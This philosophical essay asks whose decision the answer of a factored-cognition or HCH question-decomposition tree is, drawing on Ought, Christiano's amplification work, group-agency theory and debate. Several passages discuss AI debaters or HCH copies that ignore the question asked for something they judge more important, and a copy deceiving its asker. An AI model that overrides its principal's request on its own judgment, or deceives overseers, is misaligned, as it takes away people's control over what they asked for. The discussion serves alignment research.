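# Whose decision is the answer of a factored-cognition or HCH tree?

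## How a tree of small questions produces an answer

Factored cognition is a way of answering a hard question by splitting it into small subquestions, giving each one to somebody who sees little else, and combining the replies. The research non-profit Ought, which did much of the early work on it, defines it in the primer *Factored Cognition* as breaking a sophisticated task into "many small and mostly independent tasks". Whether most hard questions can be split this way is unsettled, and in a talk on the project Ought (2018) used the term for the research question of whether people can break complex thinking into small, meaningful pieces. The questions and subquestions form a tree. Each participant is a node, and the root is the participant who receives the original question and returns the final answer. In an idealised version called HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", every node is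 a copy of the same person.

Many contributors help produce an answer from such a tree, but none of them handles the whole of it, so it is unclear whose decision the answer is.

The idea came out of a problem in training AI systems, which requires some way of scoring what the system does. In the game of Go the rules provide the score, and a person can score the labelling of photographs. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, described other tasks, such as setting economic policy or managing the security of a large computer network, as "beyond human scale". A single person cannot do such work or take in enough of it to judge it. Waiting for results is slow, since a city may need ten years to learn whether its transit system works. Measuring something easier, such as users' reported satisfaction, may lead a system to manipulate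 users into giving high ratings.

Iterated amplification keeps human judgement but applies it to pieces of a task. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) gives the example of defending a collection of servers and routers. A person who could never check the whole defence can still divide the job into attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and the ways the two might interact. At the bottom of the tree, the same person can tell whether one line in a log file looks suspicious. The method only works if people can both split the task and judge very small cases.

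Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, write that oversight of AI still "bottoms out in human judgement" while the outputs grow longer and more complex. They gave human raters 3,957 safety-related items. Committees of three unaided raters got 62.5% right, against 65.3% for Sonnet, one of Anthropic's models. The researchers had picked tasks on which models still fail, so the figures do not describe ordinary work, but on items like these human checkers have no advantage over the model. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) offers an alternative to splitting the task. It starts from the same premise, that no single expert can verify superhuman work from end to end, but it leaves the task whole and divides the supervision by expertise, since some tasks are hard to split.

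### One question through a small tree

Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* uses 351 × 5,019 as its worked example. A worker with fifteen minutes can ask one helper for 300 × 5,019 and another for 51 × 5,019, then add their answers, 1,505,700 and 255,969, and reply with 1,761,669. The second helper may split 51 × 5,019 again in the same way. Any competent set of workers would return the same number, so nobody would ask whose decision it is.

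In an appendix, Christiano and colleagues sketch a tree for a policy question, the choice between two designs for a public transit system. The person at the root asks which design is more useful, which costs less, and what could go wrong with each. The person who receives the cost question splits it into questions about non-financial costs, construction, maintenance, and how to weigh costs now against costs later. One level further down, different people look up comparable projects, estimate interest rates, and consider how strongly "we" prefer the present to the future. The people above them combine these replies into answers, until the person at the root has three answers to weigh before naming a design.

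That last weighing requires value judgements about how to compare benefits and which risks to accept, as Christiano and colleagues point out. But value judgements also enter lower down, where the root may never notice them. Suppose design A costs $2 billion to build and $100 million a year to run for forty years, while design B costs $3 billion to build and $50 million a year to run over the same period. If the node in charge of time preference replies that future costs should count for 2% less with each year of delay, B's lower running costs are worth about $1.37 billion today. That exceeds the extra $1 billion for construction, so the cost node reports to the root, in one short sentence, that B is cheaper. At 6%, the same savings are worth about $0.75 billion, and the cost node's one-sentence report is that A is cheaper.

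Whether the root would know to ask about the rate depends on what each participant sees. In Ought's design, each participant works in a separate workspace that holds the question, a scratchpad, the subquestions they have asked and the answers they have received. Ought keeps the time short, fifteen minutes for example, so that nobody can build up an unrecorded understanding of the whole. The person who estimates maintenance costs does not see the branch on usefulness, need not know that a choice between two designs depends on the estimate, and never learns what the root concluded. The standing instruction in Ought's taxonomy is to return whatever most helps the agent who asked. The root sees the original question and the replies to its own subquestions, but it sees the reasoning behind those replies only if it asks further questions about it.

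Some participants see less than that. Long material, such as a book or a large table, is passed through the tree as pointers, which are references that a participant can pass along without opening. A worker may therefore apply an instruction to every item on a list without knowing what the instruction or the items are. Each question carries a budget of further calls, which the participant divides among the subquestions, so the root can still decide how much thought a branch receives, even where it has no say in what the branch concludes.

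Even the root question may not be handled by a single person. A worker who waits for helpers to answer gets extra time to think, which defeats the purpose of the short time limit. Ought thought the best remedy was to stop the clock and give the workspace to someone new after each reply, carrying over only the written notes. In such a tree, one person splits the transit question and another names the winning design.

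### HCH, and how large a tree can get

In HCH, copies of one person, rather than different people, answer the questions. Christiano (2018), in *Humans Consulting HCH*, a post he first published in 2016, imagines a man named Hugh with a machine that answers every question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. Hugh can consult a copy of Hugh, who can consult another copy, and so on. Christiano thought this was the best available way to specify precisely "a human's enlightened judgment". It draws on an older and openly circular notion of considered judgment as the answer a person would give after consulting their own considered judgment on every related question.

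The regress stops only if Hugh makes his questions smaller. If each copy of Hugh passes his question on unchanged, the chain of copies never ends and none of them does any work on the question. In the comments on the post, Vaniver described a Hugh who cannot prove a conjecture but sees that he could with three lemmas, A, B and C. The copy who receives A finds that he in turn needs Aa, Ab and Ac. The copy who receives Aa can prove it without help, and he returns the proof to the copy who asked. Christiano agreed in the same discussion that if the questions never reach ones a copy can answer without help, fixing who Hugh is does not fix what HCH answers. Several different sets of answers would satisfy the definition equally well.

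Another commenter, cousin_it, asked about a finite tree with ten levels, where each person is allowed one day of thinking and ten questions to the level below. The tree has 1 + 10 + 100 and so on up to a billion participants, or 1,111,111,111 in total, who together supply about three million person-years of work. The person at the root supplies one day of that work and reads ten answers, while nine in ten participants are on the bottom level and ask no questions.

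Christiano guessed that such a tree could get from no knowledge of calculus to general relativity, at least if its members may use pointers, and added that most people were less optimistic. The commenter remained doubtful, since a day is too short to become fluent even in calculus. Ought had also described concepts that people normally absorb over a long period as a particularly hard case for factored cognition. If the tree did succeed, the person returning the theory would have spent only one day on physics. That person could still ruin the result. Ought observes that the overall answer is wrong if the human at the top does the job badly, whereas a mistake lower down spreads only if the people who use it are not careful enough.

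Much also depends on how participants can communicate. In weak HCH, Christiano's original version, a participant receives one question, returns one answer and takes no further part. In strong HCH, participants can be consulted again and can pass references to one another. In Ought's description, the asker receives an answer along with a pointer to the helper in its state after answering, and can use the pointer to ask a follow-up question or pass it to someone else. Zhu (2018), in *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, adds direct messages between any two participants and a shared memory that all of them can read and write. Zhu also notes that by then Christiano used "HCH" on its own to mean the strong version.

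How influence travels through the tree bears on whose decision the answer is. In weak HCH, influence passes only between an asker and a helper, so a node on the bottom level can affect the root only through the people above it, each of whom had a chance to object. With a shared memory, a note left in one branch can change what happens in another without passing through anyone above both.

Strong HCH is also more powerful. *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* offers a proof that a tree with pointers can, given ideally trained participants, solve any problem that a computer program is sure to finish. The same post's proof for plain-text messages covered only problems that fit within a limited amount of memory, a bound that a follow-up post raised. In the proof for trees with pointers, each participant carries out a single step of a Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer,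 by reading a symbol, applying a fixed rule and passing the result on. Such a tree could settle a very hard question without anyone in it forming a view on it. Zhu compares the humans in a strong HCH to ants in a colony.

### From the tree to a trained model

Hiring a billion people for a day each is infeasible, so the practical proposal alternates between amplification and distillation instead of building the full tree. Amplification makes an overseer more capable by letting it delegate subquestions to assistants. Distillation trains one model to give directly the answers that the amplified overseer would give.

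In the scheme of Christiano and colleagues, a human expert H receives a question Q and asks the current model, X, a subquestion. H reads the reply, asks another, and after a fixed number of exchanges writes an answer A. The researchers then train X to produce A when given Q. At the start X answers at random, so H can't rely on it. X soon learns the simple questions that H can answer unaided, which lets H answer slightly harder ones with X's help, and X learns those next. If H asks two subquestions each time, n rounds correspond to a tree of roughly 2ⁿ participants, although H splits each question only once per round.

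When all goes well, the final model approximates what "an exponentially large team of copies of H" would have said, and the tree is no longer used. Christiano and colleagues expect the model to often reach its answers in a quite different way from how the human split the question. They see this as an advantage, since working through separate pieces can be very inefficient.

They ran small experiments on five algorithmic puzzles, including finding the shortest path through a network of 64 points, and used a hand-written program instead of a person to split the questions. The method learned almost as quickly as ordinary training on the correct answers. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 demonstrations of how to split a question, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of worked examples. They acknowledge that these results don't address whether people can split interesting real-world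 problems.

### Three senses of "whose decision"

Asking whose decision an answer is may mean asking whose judgment it expresses (authorship), whose choice would have changed it (control), or who owes an account of it when somebody objects (answerability). When a person chooses lunch alone, the answer to all three questions is that person, which is probably why people ordinarily use one phrase for all of them.

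One person can make a judgment, another can choose to use it, and a third can have to answer for it. Suppose a newspaper reprints a retired critic's harsh old review of a restaurant. The verdict is the critic's, though nobody consulted her about reprinting it. The weekend editor picked the review from the archive and could have picked another piece. When the restaurant complains, the publisher has to reply.

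Speaking an answer is different from being its author, having control over it, or being responsible for it. Goodwin (2007), in *Interactive Footing*, discusses a story that a woman named Ann tells at table. When she and her husband Don visited friends in their new house, Don asked whether they had chosen the wallpaper or had to accept it. In terms Goodwin takes from the sociologist Erving Goffman, Ann is the animator, because she speaks the words. Don is the author, who put the words together, and also the principal, who is socially responsible for their effect, so the insult is his and not Ann's. The root of a tree is always the animator of the final answer, but this leaves open whether it is also the author, whether it had control, and whether it should be held responsible for the result.

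In the transit example, the three could each point to a different party. The preference for design B might rest mainly on the judgment of whoever chose 2%. A different choice there would have reversed the cost comparison, but a root that gave less weight to cost might also have reversed the final verdict. Residents who lose their bus route will want an explanation from the official who commissioned the exercise, and that official may never have been a node in the tree.

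There are four competing views about whose decision the answer is. The first is that it is the root person's own judgment, extended further than that person could have taken it alone. The second is that it belongs to the collective, much as a firm's decision belongs to the firm and not to any one employee. The third is that it belongs to the tree's designer, who wrote the rules for splitting questions and combining answers. The fourth is that many people each settled something small, but neither any one of them nor the group decided the answer.

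## The view that the answer is the root person's own judgment

On the first view, HCH contains only one person, Hugh, so the answer must be his. He splits the question, answers the parts, and combines the replies, and the tree only gives him more time. *Paul's research agenda FAQ* describes HCH in similar terms, as an attempt to capture what someone would think about a topic after thinking about it "for arbitrarily long amounts of time".

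Choosing a house illustrates this view. A buyer might be open to hundreds of cities, each with dozens of neighbourhoods that differ in safety, price and how pleasant they are to walk around. If the buyer had decades to spare, they would visit them all. If they had many clones instead, they could send one to look into each feature of each neighbourhood, have another form an overall view of the place, and compare the neighbourhoods in pairs until one was left. Most people would say that the buyer had chosen the house.

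The transit example also looks different if every node is Hugh, because the discount rate that decides the cost comparison is then at least a rate Hugh himself would give if asked.

### Considered judgment as a fixed point

Christiano's case for this view grew out of an attempt to specify what a person wants without writing it all down. In *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012), he offered what he believed was the first precise goal of this kind that did not obviously lead to terrible results, though he did not think it adequate for controlling AI. In Arbital's *Indirect decision theory*, he defined the value of a possible world as how good he would judge it to be "after an idealized process of reflection". Considered judgment replaces that unspecified process with a procedure.

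A person receives a question, Q, as a computer file and has a few days to write an answer in another file. They may do anything they would normally do, such as run an experiment, write a program or ring a friend. They can also call a function, J, which takes any question and returns an answer at once. R[Q, J] stands for the answer the person writes, and R[J] for all the answers they would write with J's help, across every possible question. R[J] should be at least as good as J, since the person can always copy J's answer and can often improve on it.

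Suppose that, for every question, J already returns exactly what the person would write after several days of work with J's help. Then J = R[J], and J is the person's considered judgment. Christiano calls this a reflective equilibrium because further reflection leaves the person's views unchanged. Philosophers use the same term for a state that someone reaches by adjusting general principles and verdicts on particular cases until they fit together. In Christiano's version, J's answers have to match the answers the person would give after consulting J.

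Chess makes the equation easier to follow. Suppose Hugh has to decide whether White, who is about to move, can force a win. He asks J about the position after each of White's legal moves and answers yes if White wins in any of them. By definition, J's answer about a position is what Hugh would say if he received it. In each of these positions it is Black's turn, so he would ask J about the position after each of Black's replies and answer yes only if White wins in all of them. Suppose that in one position Black has two legal replies, and White can give checkmate immediately after either. The Hughs who receive the resulting positions can see the mate, so they answer yes without consulting anyone. The Hugh who asked about those positions then answers yes, and so does the Hugh who received the original question.

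If J is right about the positions one move ahead, then R[J] is right about the current one. Since J and R[J] are the same, J must be right about every position from which the game is sure to end. Even a weak player who followed this routine would judge such positions perfectly. But a chess game can also loop, so that the verdict on a position depends, several moves later, on the verdict on that same position. In that case, "White wins" may satisfy J = R[J] just as well as the correct answer, a draw. In the comments on Christiano's post, Vaniver suggested that Hugh could guard against such loops by passing down a record of all the questions that led to the current one.

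A J with the required property may not exist if J must give a fixed answer to each question. Suppose Hugh decides to answer a certain yes-or-no question with the opposite of J's answer. Then neither yes nor no satisfies J = R[J]. Christiano avoids this problem by letting J answer at random. If J answers yes with probability p, Hugh answers yes with probability 1 − p, and the two are equal when p is one half.

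Brouwer's fixed point theorem covers the general case. It applies to any region of finite-dimensional space that is closed, bounded and convex, meaning that a straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. Any continuous function from such a region to itself leaves at least one point where it was. Christiano limits each file to a gigabyte, so there are finitely many questions and answers, and a randomised J amounts to an extremely long but finite list of probabilities. The set of all such lists is closed, bounded and convex. Hugh can call J only finitely many times in a few days, so a small change in J's probabilities makes only a small change in his own. By the theorem, then, at least one J equals R[J].

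The best argument for the first view is that, as long as the questions keep getting smaller until Hugh can answer them unaided, the result depends on the question, on Hugh and on his working conditions. No one else's judgment affects it unless Hugh chooses to call a friend. But Christiano has always been modest about how well the definition captures a person's wiser self. In an earlier version of the HCH post, he called it "a pretty problematic model" of enlightened judgment and added that there were not yet many contenders.

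Adam Shimi separates three perspectives on HCH because he found that people used the idea in confusingly different ways. As a philosophical abstraction, HCH is a precise version of a vague idea, and people can test it against their intuitions about enlightened judgment, such as that this judgment shouldn't change without new information. As an intermediate alignment scheme, it is a target for practical methods, and the interesting problems are whether anyone can approximate it and how efficiently. As a model of computation, it is like a Turing machine with a human being as its basic part. The claim that the answer is Hugh's own belongs to the philosophical perspective. Neither a proof that some kind of HCH can solve a large class of problems nor an experiment in which people split questions successfully supports that claim.

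### More than one equilibrium

The equation may have many solutions. Suppose Hugh answers a hard yes-or-no question by asking J three times and taking the majority answer. If J says yes with probability p, Hugh says yes with probability 3p² − 2p³, which equals p when p is 0, 1/2 or 1. So a J that always says no, a J that tosses a coin and a J that always says yes are all in reflective equilibrium with Hugh, whose habits are the same in each case. It would be arbitrary to call any one of them his judgment.

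Some solutions to the equation are worse than arbitrary. In the comments on Christiano's post, cousin_it imagined a "universal answer" that brainwashes whoever reads it into returning the same answer, and also an HCH irrationally convinced that God exists, with a proof it cannot communicate. Christiano himself had considered a text, V, that leads Hugh to answer any question with V. If J always returns V and Hugh always reads it, the equation holds, even though V has nothing to do with what Hugh thinks.

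Christiano thought such an extreme outcome unlikely. Hugh can answer some questions without consulting J, and he would have no reason to answer those with V. It is also unclear whether any text has this power over a reader. Christiano expected that Hugh could scrutinise his own reasoning closely enough to catch any plausible failure. He compared the problem to computing with unreliable parts, where checking helps if it removes errors faster than it introduces them. If Hugh could not do this, Christiano would fall back on questions that are certain to reach an end. He told cousin_it that somebody has to rule out a bad solution, and that he wouldn't count on a method "magically finding the answer".

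The less exotic cases may be harder to rule out. A pattern of flashing lights that hypnotised its reader would stop spreading as soon as one Hugh copied it slightly wrong. But an exaggerated version of an enthusiasm Hugh already has could survive bad copying, because each Hugh who received a garbled version would tend to correct it. Such an answer is more plausibly Hugh's own than V is, even if reading it would embarrass him.

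Another worry is that Hugh may not be clever enough. Christiano's example is a four-year-old, whose considered judgment about political economy would probably be no better than the child's first reaction. An adult with only a few seconds per question might do no better. Christiano replied that there may be a threshold. Unlike four-year-olds, adults know to ask how they should approach a question, and in a few days they have time to use the answer.

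*Paul's research agenda FAQ* illustrates this idea with a chain of guesses about Fermat's last theorem. Suppose someone with an IQ of 180 who knew only arithmetic could prove it in 2,000 years, and that each 20-point drop in IQ, down to 120, makes progress 100 times slower. Then someone with an IQ of 120 could prove it in 2,000 × 100 × 100 × 100 years, or two billion. The ten-level tree from the comments on HCH supplied only about three million person-years, but three more levels would bring it to about three billion. None of these ratios is based on measurements, and the estimate also assumes that a billion separate days are as useful as an unbroken stretch of the same length.

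The four-year-old is a problem for the view that considered judgment is the right answer. The example is less of a problem for the claim that the root person is the answer's author, because a child's muddled view of taxation is still the child's. If the threshold exists, it matters little that Hugh is the root person on questions of fact, since any patient adult would eventually prove the same theorem and nobody would call it Hugh's decision. His claim to be the author matters most on questions of value, where there is less reason to expect another person in his place to reach the same answer.

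### One person, many short lives

Each Hugh in the tree thinks for a few days at most, starting from the same memories, and passes on a written answer. None of them thinks for two billion years, so the first view requires counting a great many short episodes as one long deliberation.

A historian who spends ten years on a book also relies on notes whose reasoning she has forgotten, and the book is still hers. But she changes her mind over those years, and what she learns in the archives affects how she reads everything afterward, whereas the Hugh who reads a summary of the archives learns only what the summary contains.

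The difference could change the answer. Suppose one Hugh in the transit tree thinks about running costs and decides to discount the future at 2% a year. Another, who is thinking about flood damage, settles on 6%. A single Hugh who had worked on both would have noticed the two rates and had to choose between them. In the tree, the root may receive two short conclusions, each based on a different rate. Both rates are Hugh's, but he might reject the combination if he saw it. Christiano's definition does allow Hugh to ask J what he has overlooked, or whether his method has a flaw, and a careful Hugh might find the inconsistency that way if he thought to ask.

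Hugh's copies start with the same values, but they can also come to want different things. One copy might receive a question containing a sound proof that he will be tortured forever unless he gives a particular reply. He would then have a strong motive to deceive the Hugh who asked the question and has never seen the proof.

Some defenders of HCH say it does not need to resemble a person thinking for a long time. They use the comparison to aid intuition and admit that the two share no structure. For safety, they think it would be enough for a very large team of copies of a non-expert to do as well as an expert. Enough copies of a business owner, for example, might draft a contract as well as someone who already knew how. They also point out that a person who lived for ten thousand years might not keep his present values. Both points seem fair, but the contract argument concerns ability.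 A good law firm could also match the expert, and the contract would still not be the owner's own work.

The argument from identity is even weaker in practice. Joe Collman, a critic of several assumptions behind HCH, points out that H in a real project would almost certainly be a group of researchers with software and outside advisers, so "human process" describes H better than "human" does. Copies of this process would share the same procedures and perhaps the same blind spots, but the answer would not belong to any one person. If the researchers took turns, the nodes would not even be copies of the same group.

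Christiano's plans moved away from the picture of Hugh in a box. According to *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, which he endorsed as a reasonable account of his views, each box should contain a corrigible AI assistant. Corrigible here means roughly that the assistant tries to help and checks with its overseer when unsure what the overseer would approve of. The user should expect the amplified assistant to reason in ways they approve of, but shouldn't expect it to think as they do or reach the same conclusions. This is a considerably weaker claim than the one about Hugh, since a person can approve of how a doctor reaches a diagnosis without having made the diagnosis.

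### When Hugh answers a different question

Even a perfect HCH, with one real person at every node, might not answer the question it receives. Collman first made this argument about debate, a training scheme in which two AI systems argue for rival answers and a human judge picks the winner. In *Optimal play in human-judged Debate usually won’t answer your question*, the example question is "What is 2 + 2?" Alice answers 4. Bob ignores the question, describes something people could do immediately to reduce the risk of human extinction, and argues convincingly that choosing his answer would be best for the world.

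The judge's instructions are to pick the better answer to the question. But a judge who cares about consequences will set the instructions aside if enough is at stake, and a sufficiently capable debater can always find something more valuable to offer than 4. The debaters therefore learn to stop answering questions. Bob can't simply add the sum at the start, because answers have a maximum length and he could use those words for something more useful.

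Several readers objected that the judge has already read Bob's plan and can use it while still declaring Alice the winner. Collman replied that the verdict also trains the debaters. Suppose the building is on fire and someone asks what time to have lunch. One debater suggests one o'clock and the other shouts about the fire. Almost any judge would want to encourage the second debater, even though the first answered the question better. Another objection was that a rational judge would refuse to train a system to ignore questions, because the judge would foresee the harm. Collman accepted that ignoring the question may be harmful as a general habit, but thought a judge could still believe, sometimes correctly, that this case was an exception. If a well-aligned system sometimes ignores the question for good reasons, ignoring it is no longer strong evidence that something has gone wrong.

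Collman was more than 99% confident that the problem exists for perfect debaters and a human judge who cares about consequences, and 70% confident that it matters in practice and has no easy fix. The post treats the implications for HCH as less clear-cut. HCH has no debaters trying to win Hugh over, but Hugh can ask his copies what he should be thinking about, and they may well find something more important than the question he was asked.

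Collman gives a deliberately contrived example for HCH. Somebody asks HCH for the capital of France, and Hugh knows that the reply "42" will save the world and that any other reply will doom it. A decent Hugh answers "42", so a faithful HCH does too. The same reasoning covers milder cases. If an honest answer would do some good, but the answer to a better question would do a thousand times more, Hugh has a reason to answer the better question. Ought's standing instruction to return whatever most helps the person asking seems to permit this.

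One response is to ask for a meeker system, which works on whatever question it receives, even a foolish one. Its users could then ask it to help design a wiser successor. Collman replied that this gives up the reason for thinking HCH is safe, which is that it does what the person would do, whereas a meek HCH sometimes wouldn't. Rejecting off-topic replies wouldn't change what Hugh wants either. If he believed that only "42" could save the world, he would look for a way to convey the number in an answer about Paris.

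A judge or a Hugh who always followed the rules would avoid the difficulty. For debate, Collman imagined recruiting "Kant 2.0", a judge committed to duty over consequences, but doubted that it would work. A clever enough debater might argue him out of his principles, and if nobody could, few people would want a powerful system to share those principles. Restricting answers to yes or no or a fixed list works better in practice, but many useful questions have no such list, and sometimes the only safe answer is that the question rests on a mistake.

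If Hugh says "42", he expresses his judgment about what matters, but he also refuses the request. If Hugh asked the question himself, a defender of the first view has to say whether his decision was what he asked for or what he would have wanted on further thought. If somebody else asked, Hugh has almost certainly decided something on that person's behalf. Their values will differ from his in some respects, however carefully they chose him. They also can't fully rely on his past conduct, because Hugh with a billion copies has options that the ordinary Hugh never had, and a man who has never bribed anyone might behave differently with a trillion dollars.

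### Advice from a better-informed self

Philosophers have long disagreed about a similar figure, an idealized version of a person. Peter Railton proposed that a person's good is what they would want themselves to want in their actual situation, if they were fully and vividly informed and made no errors of reasoning. Michael Smith gave a related account of reasons for action, in which a fully rational version of the person advises the real one. He borrowed the example of a squash player who has just lost badly. A fully rational version of the player would shake the winner's hand, but the actual player is so angry that he would hit the winner if he got that close, so the sensible advice is to leave.

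Theories of this kind can claim either that the adviser is a reliable guide to what is good anyway, or that the adviser's verdict makes it good. *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* (Shemmer 2011) criticises Griffin, who held that it is only reasonable to desire what is desirable or good. On Griffin's view, a well-informed desire responds to value and doesn't create it. The first view of HCH needs something closer to the second claim. If Hugh's copies are only a good instrument for finding the right answer, what they find is not his decision.

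Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argued that the whole approach was unworkable. To compare the lives open to someone, the adviser would need to know what each was like from the inside, and no one person can have all of that knowledge at once. Sobel's example was an Amish life lived in ignorance of the alternatives. An adviser who already knows the alternatives can't experience that life as the person living it would.

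HCH appears to avoid this, since no copy has to know everything. One Hugh can study farming life and another can study city life. But a third has to compare them using only the two reports. If a report can't convey what a life is like, splitting the work between copies has only moved the difficulty to the Hugh who combines the answers. This may not matter much for a question like the transit design, but it would matter a good deal if Hugh asked whether to have children.

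Connie Rosati's criticism bears more directly on whose decision it is. According to Norlin's (1995) review, Rosati holds that what is good for someone must connect with what that person cares about, and that becoming fully informed might change a person so much that this connection is lost. *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments* (Beaulieu 1997) describes another part of the argument. Full-information theories identify a person with their present motives, but people also have ideals about what kind of person to be, which can conflict with those motives.

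HCH does better on the first point than on the second. Each copy is Hugh as he is today, given a few days and some extra answers, so no adviser in the tree is transformed or alien. But if Hugh is short-tempered and wishes he weren't, every copy is short-tempered too. Beaulieu responds to Rosati by counting a person's ideals among their motives. On that account, every copy also wishes to be more patient, and any of them could ask J what a more patient Hugh would say. However, the copy might not follow the answer, as the squash player example shows.

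Even if these problems were solved and HCH returned exactly what Hugh would conclude under ideal conditions, Hugh might still ask why that conclusion should count as his own decision. Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, raises this kind of doubt about the popular theory that what someone should value depends on what an idealised version of them would value. Carlsmith worries that the theory is circular and that it may pick out no single answer, much as J = R[J] may have several solutions. Carlsmith also worries that it makes people passive, as though their values were already settled elsewhere and they only had to discover them, when in his view people have to create themselves, "often in the here and now".

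Carlsmith doesn't object to consulting imagined selves, even a whole civilisation of them, provided the person who consults them takes responsibility for the decision. HCH can plausibly be treated the same way. If the real Hugh sits at the root, reads the replies and gives an answer he is prepared to stand by, the decision is his in much the same sense as any he makes after taking advice. If the root is only another copy, the real Hugh receives advice from someone extremely like him, which he can accept or reject. If a machine acts on the copy's answer without showing it to him, he has no chance to accept or reject it.

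## The view that the answer belongs to the collective

If hired strangers fill the tree instead of copies of Hugh, the answer isn't any one person's decision. People who hold the collective view don't find this odd. Newspapers can report that a court acquitted someone or that a central bank raised interest rates without implying that every judge or committee member wanted the result. On this view, the tree chose design B in the same sense.

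The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit developed the best-known theory of such groups, mainly in their book *Group Agency* (2011). They think an agent needs states that represent the world, states that move it to act, and the capacity to process these states and act on them at least somewhat rationally. They define the states by their function, so something without a brain, such as a company, can be an agent. List's *Group knowledge and group rationality* contrasts the people who happen to be in London's Leicester Square at a given moment with an expert panel that publishes a joint report. The crowd has no way to form a collective view, whereas the panel has a procedure for turning its members' judgments into a group judgment.

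### Three judges and a contract

Such a procedure can produce a group judgment that most members reject. Suppose a customer sues a builder, and the law makes the builder liable only if the contract was valid and the builder broke it. Three judges hold these opinions:

| | Was the contract valid? | Did the builder break it? | Is the builder liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
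| Judge B | Yes | No | No |
| Judge C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge's views are consistent, but the majority accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. List and Pettit call this the discursive dilemma. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation*, the court can either vote on the premises and derive the verdict, in which case the builder loses, or vote directly on the verdict, in which case the builder wins.

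Conversely, a majority can accept a conclusion while rejecting each of the grounds for it. In an example from *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, the law requires a retrial if the first trial used inadmissible evidence or if the police forced a confession. One judge finds only that the evidence was inadmissible, another finds only that the confession was forced, and a third finds neither. Two of the three therefore favour a retrial, although each ground has the support of only one judge.

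List and Pettit proved in 2002 that changing the voting rule doesn't solve the problem in general. They considered procedures that accept any combination of consistent individual opinions, give everyone's opinion equal weight, and settle each proposition by applying the same rule to the opinions on that proposition alone. No such procedure always gives the group a complete and consistent set of judgments.

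The builder's case shows why. If all opinions count equally and the same rule applies to every proposition, whether the court accepts a proposition depends only on how many judges support it. "The contract was valid", "the builder broke it" and "the builder is not liable" have two supporters each, so the court must accept all three or reject all three. Accepting them is a contradiction, and rejecting them means holding the builder liable under a contract that the court considers invalid.

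A group that wants to be consistent therefore has to let its judgment on some questions differ from what its members think about those questions. *Group Agency and Supervenience* argues that a rational group's judgment on a proposition must depend on its members' whole sets of judgments, and can't depend only on what they think about that proposition. For example, someone who knew only that two of three judges considered the builder not liable couldn't tell what the court had decided. The dependence on members' whole sets of judgments is supposed to make group agency less mysterious, because those judgments and the procedure together still determine everything the group thinks.

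Not everyone thinks the dilemma reveals anything about group minds. *What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency* reports a first empirical test of the argument and finds no break between the attitudes of groups and those of their members. It finds only that people expect more rationality from an individual than majority voting can deliver, which is a problem for those who design institutions. This objection has some force, because a spreadsheet that calculated the verdict from the judges' votes on the two premises would be as consistent as a court that did the same, and nobody would say the spreadsheet had a view about the builder. The dilemma shows that a group's answer can differ from the one most of its members would give, but it takes a further argument to show that the group itself gave it.

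### A tree as a panel of specialists

List's own example is a committee of three experts on air pollution, here called Ana, Ben and Cleo, who must say whether a city's residents face a significantly increased risk of respiratory disease. Ana thinks that the average level of fine particles exceeds 50 micrograms per cubic metre and that a level above 50 increases the risk, so she concludes that the residents are in danger. Ben agrees about the level but thinks it is harmless. Cleo thinks that such a level would be harmful but that the air is cleaner than that. Ben and Cleo therefore both reject the conclusion, and the committee's opinions have the same pattern as the judges'.

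List describes a "distributed premise-based procedure" in which each member judges only the premise they specialise in. If several members share a premise, they decide it by majority vote. The group then derives its conclusion from the judgments on the premises. A decomposition tree has the same form. The root receives the question about disease, asks one helper about the particle level and another about its effects, and combines the two replies.

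Suppose Ben gets the question about the level and Cleo gets the one about its effects. Both answer yes, so the root's answer is that the residents are in danger. Two of the three experts would reject that answer if asked, and those two are Ben and Cleo, whose work produced it. If Ana had been asked about the level and Ben about its effects, the committee would have reached the opposite conclusion, even though nobody's opinions would have changed.

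The effect can be more extreme with more premises. Suppose a conclusion depends on ten claims, and each of ten helpers accepts the claim assigned to them but doubts one of the other nine. The root receives ten yeses and returns a conclusion that all ten helpers consider false. The root may have no opinion on any of the claims beyond what was in the replies.

Filling the tree with copies of Hugh makes a discursive dilemma less likely, because people who agree about everything can't produce one. But the copies agree only at the start. After a day with the measuring instruments, one Hugh may come to trust the readings, while another, who spent the day reading about lungs, still doubts them.

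List also shows that the way a group chooses its premises can matter as much as its members' opinions. If the pollution committee votes on the particle level and the risk of disease, and then derives its position on the link between them, it concludes that the level is high and the residents are safe. In a tree, whoever splits a question makes this kind of choice. A root that asks directly whether hospitals are seeing more respiratory disease has in effect picked a different premise.

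The tree's answer can still be right. List's calculations show that a group can reliably find a truth that most of its members deny. Suppose each member has a 54% chance of judging each of two premises correctly, and errors are independent. If both premises are true, only about 29% of the members will accept both, and therefore the conclusion, so a large group voting directly on the conclusion will almost certainly reject it wrongly. If 1,001 such people vote on each premise instead, the group will get both right about 99% of the time. Probably the best reason to credit the group with the answer is that it can get right what its typical member gets wrong.

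An ordinary tree, however, has only one helper for each question, so it has no majority to cancel out individual errors. Two helpers who are each right 54% of the time will both be right only 29% of the time. The tree has to get its accuracy from better work on smaller questions, or from putting the same question to several helpers. List calculates that if fifty people who are each 60% reliable split into two groups of specialists, their reliability only has to rise to about 64% to make up for the smaller number of votes on each premise.

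A tree may be less prone than a court to members misreporting their views. Under premise-based voting, a judge who wants the builder to win has a reason to deny that the contract was valid, even if he thinks it was. A helper who doesn't know what a question is for can't easily slant the answer this way.

### Whether a tree meets the conditions for agency

A group needs more than a consistent procedure to be an agent. List says that a group agent's behaviour toward the outside world must "robustly satisfy certain rationality conditions", which implies some continuity between decisions. But the nodes of a tree may disappear after a single answer. How much this matters depends on whether the tree is weak HCH, where each participant answers only once, or strong HCH, where participants can go back to one another.

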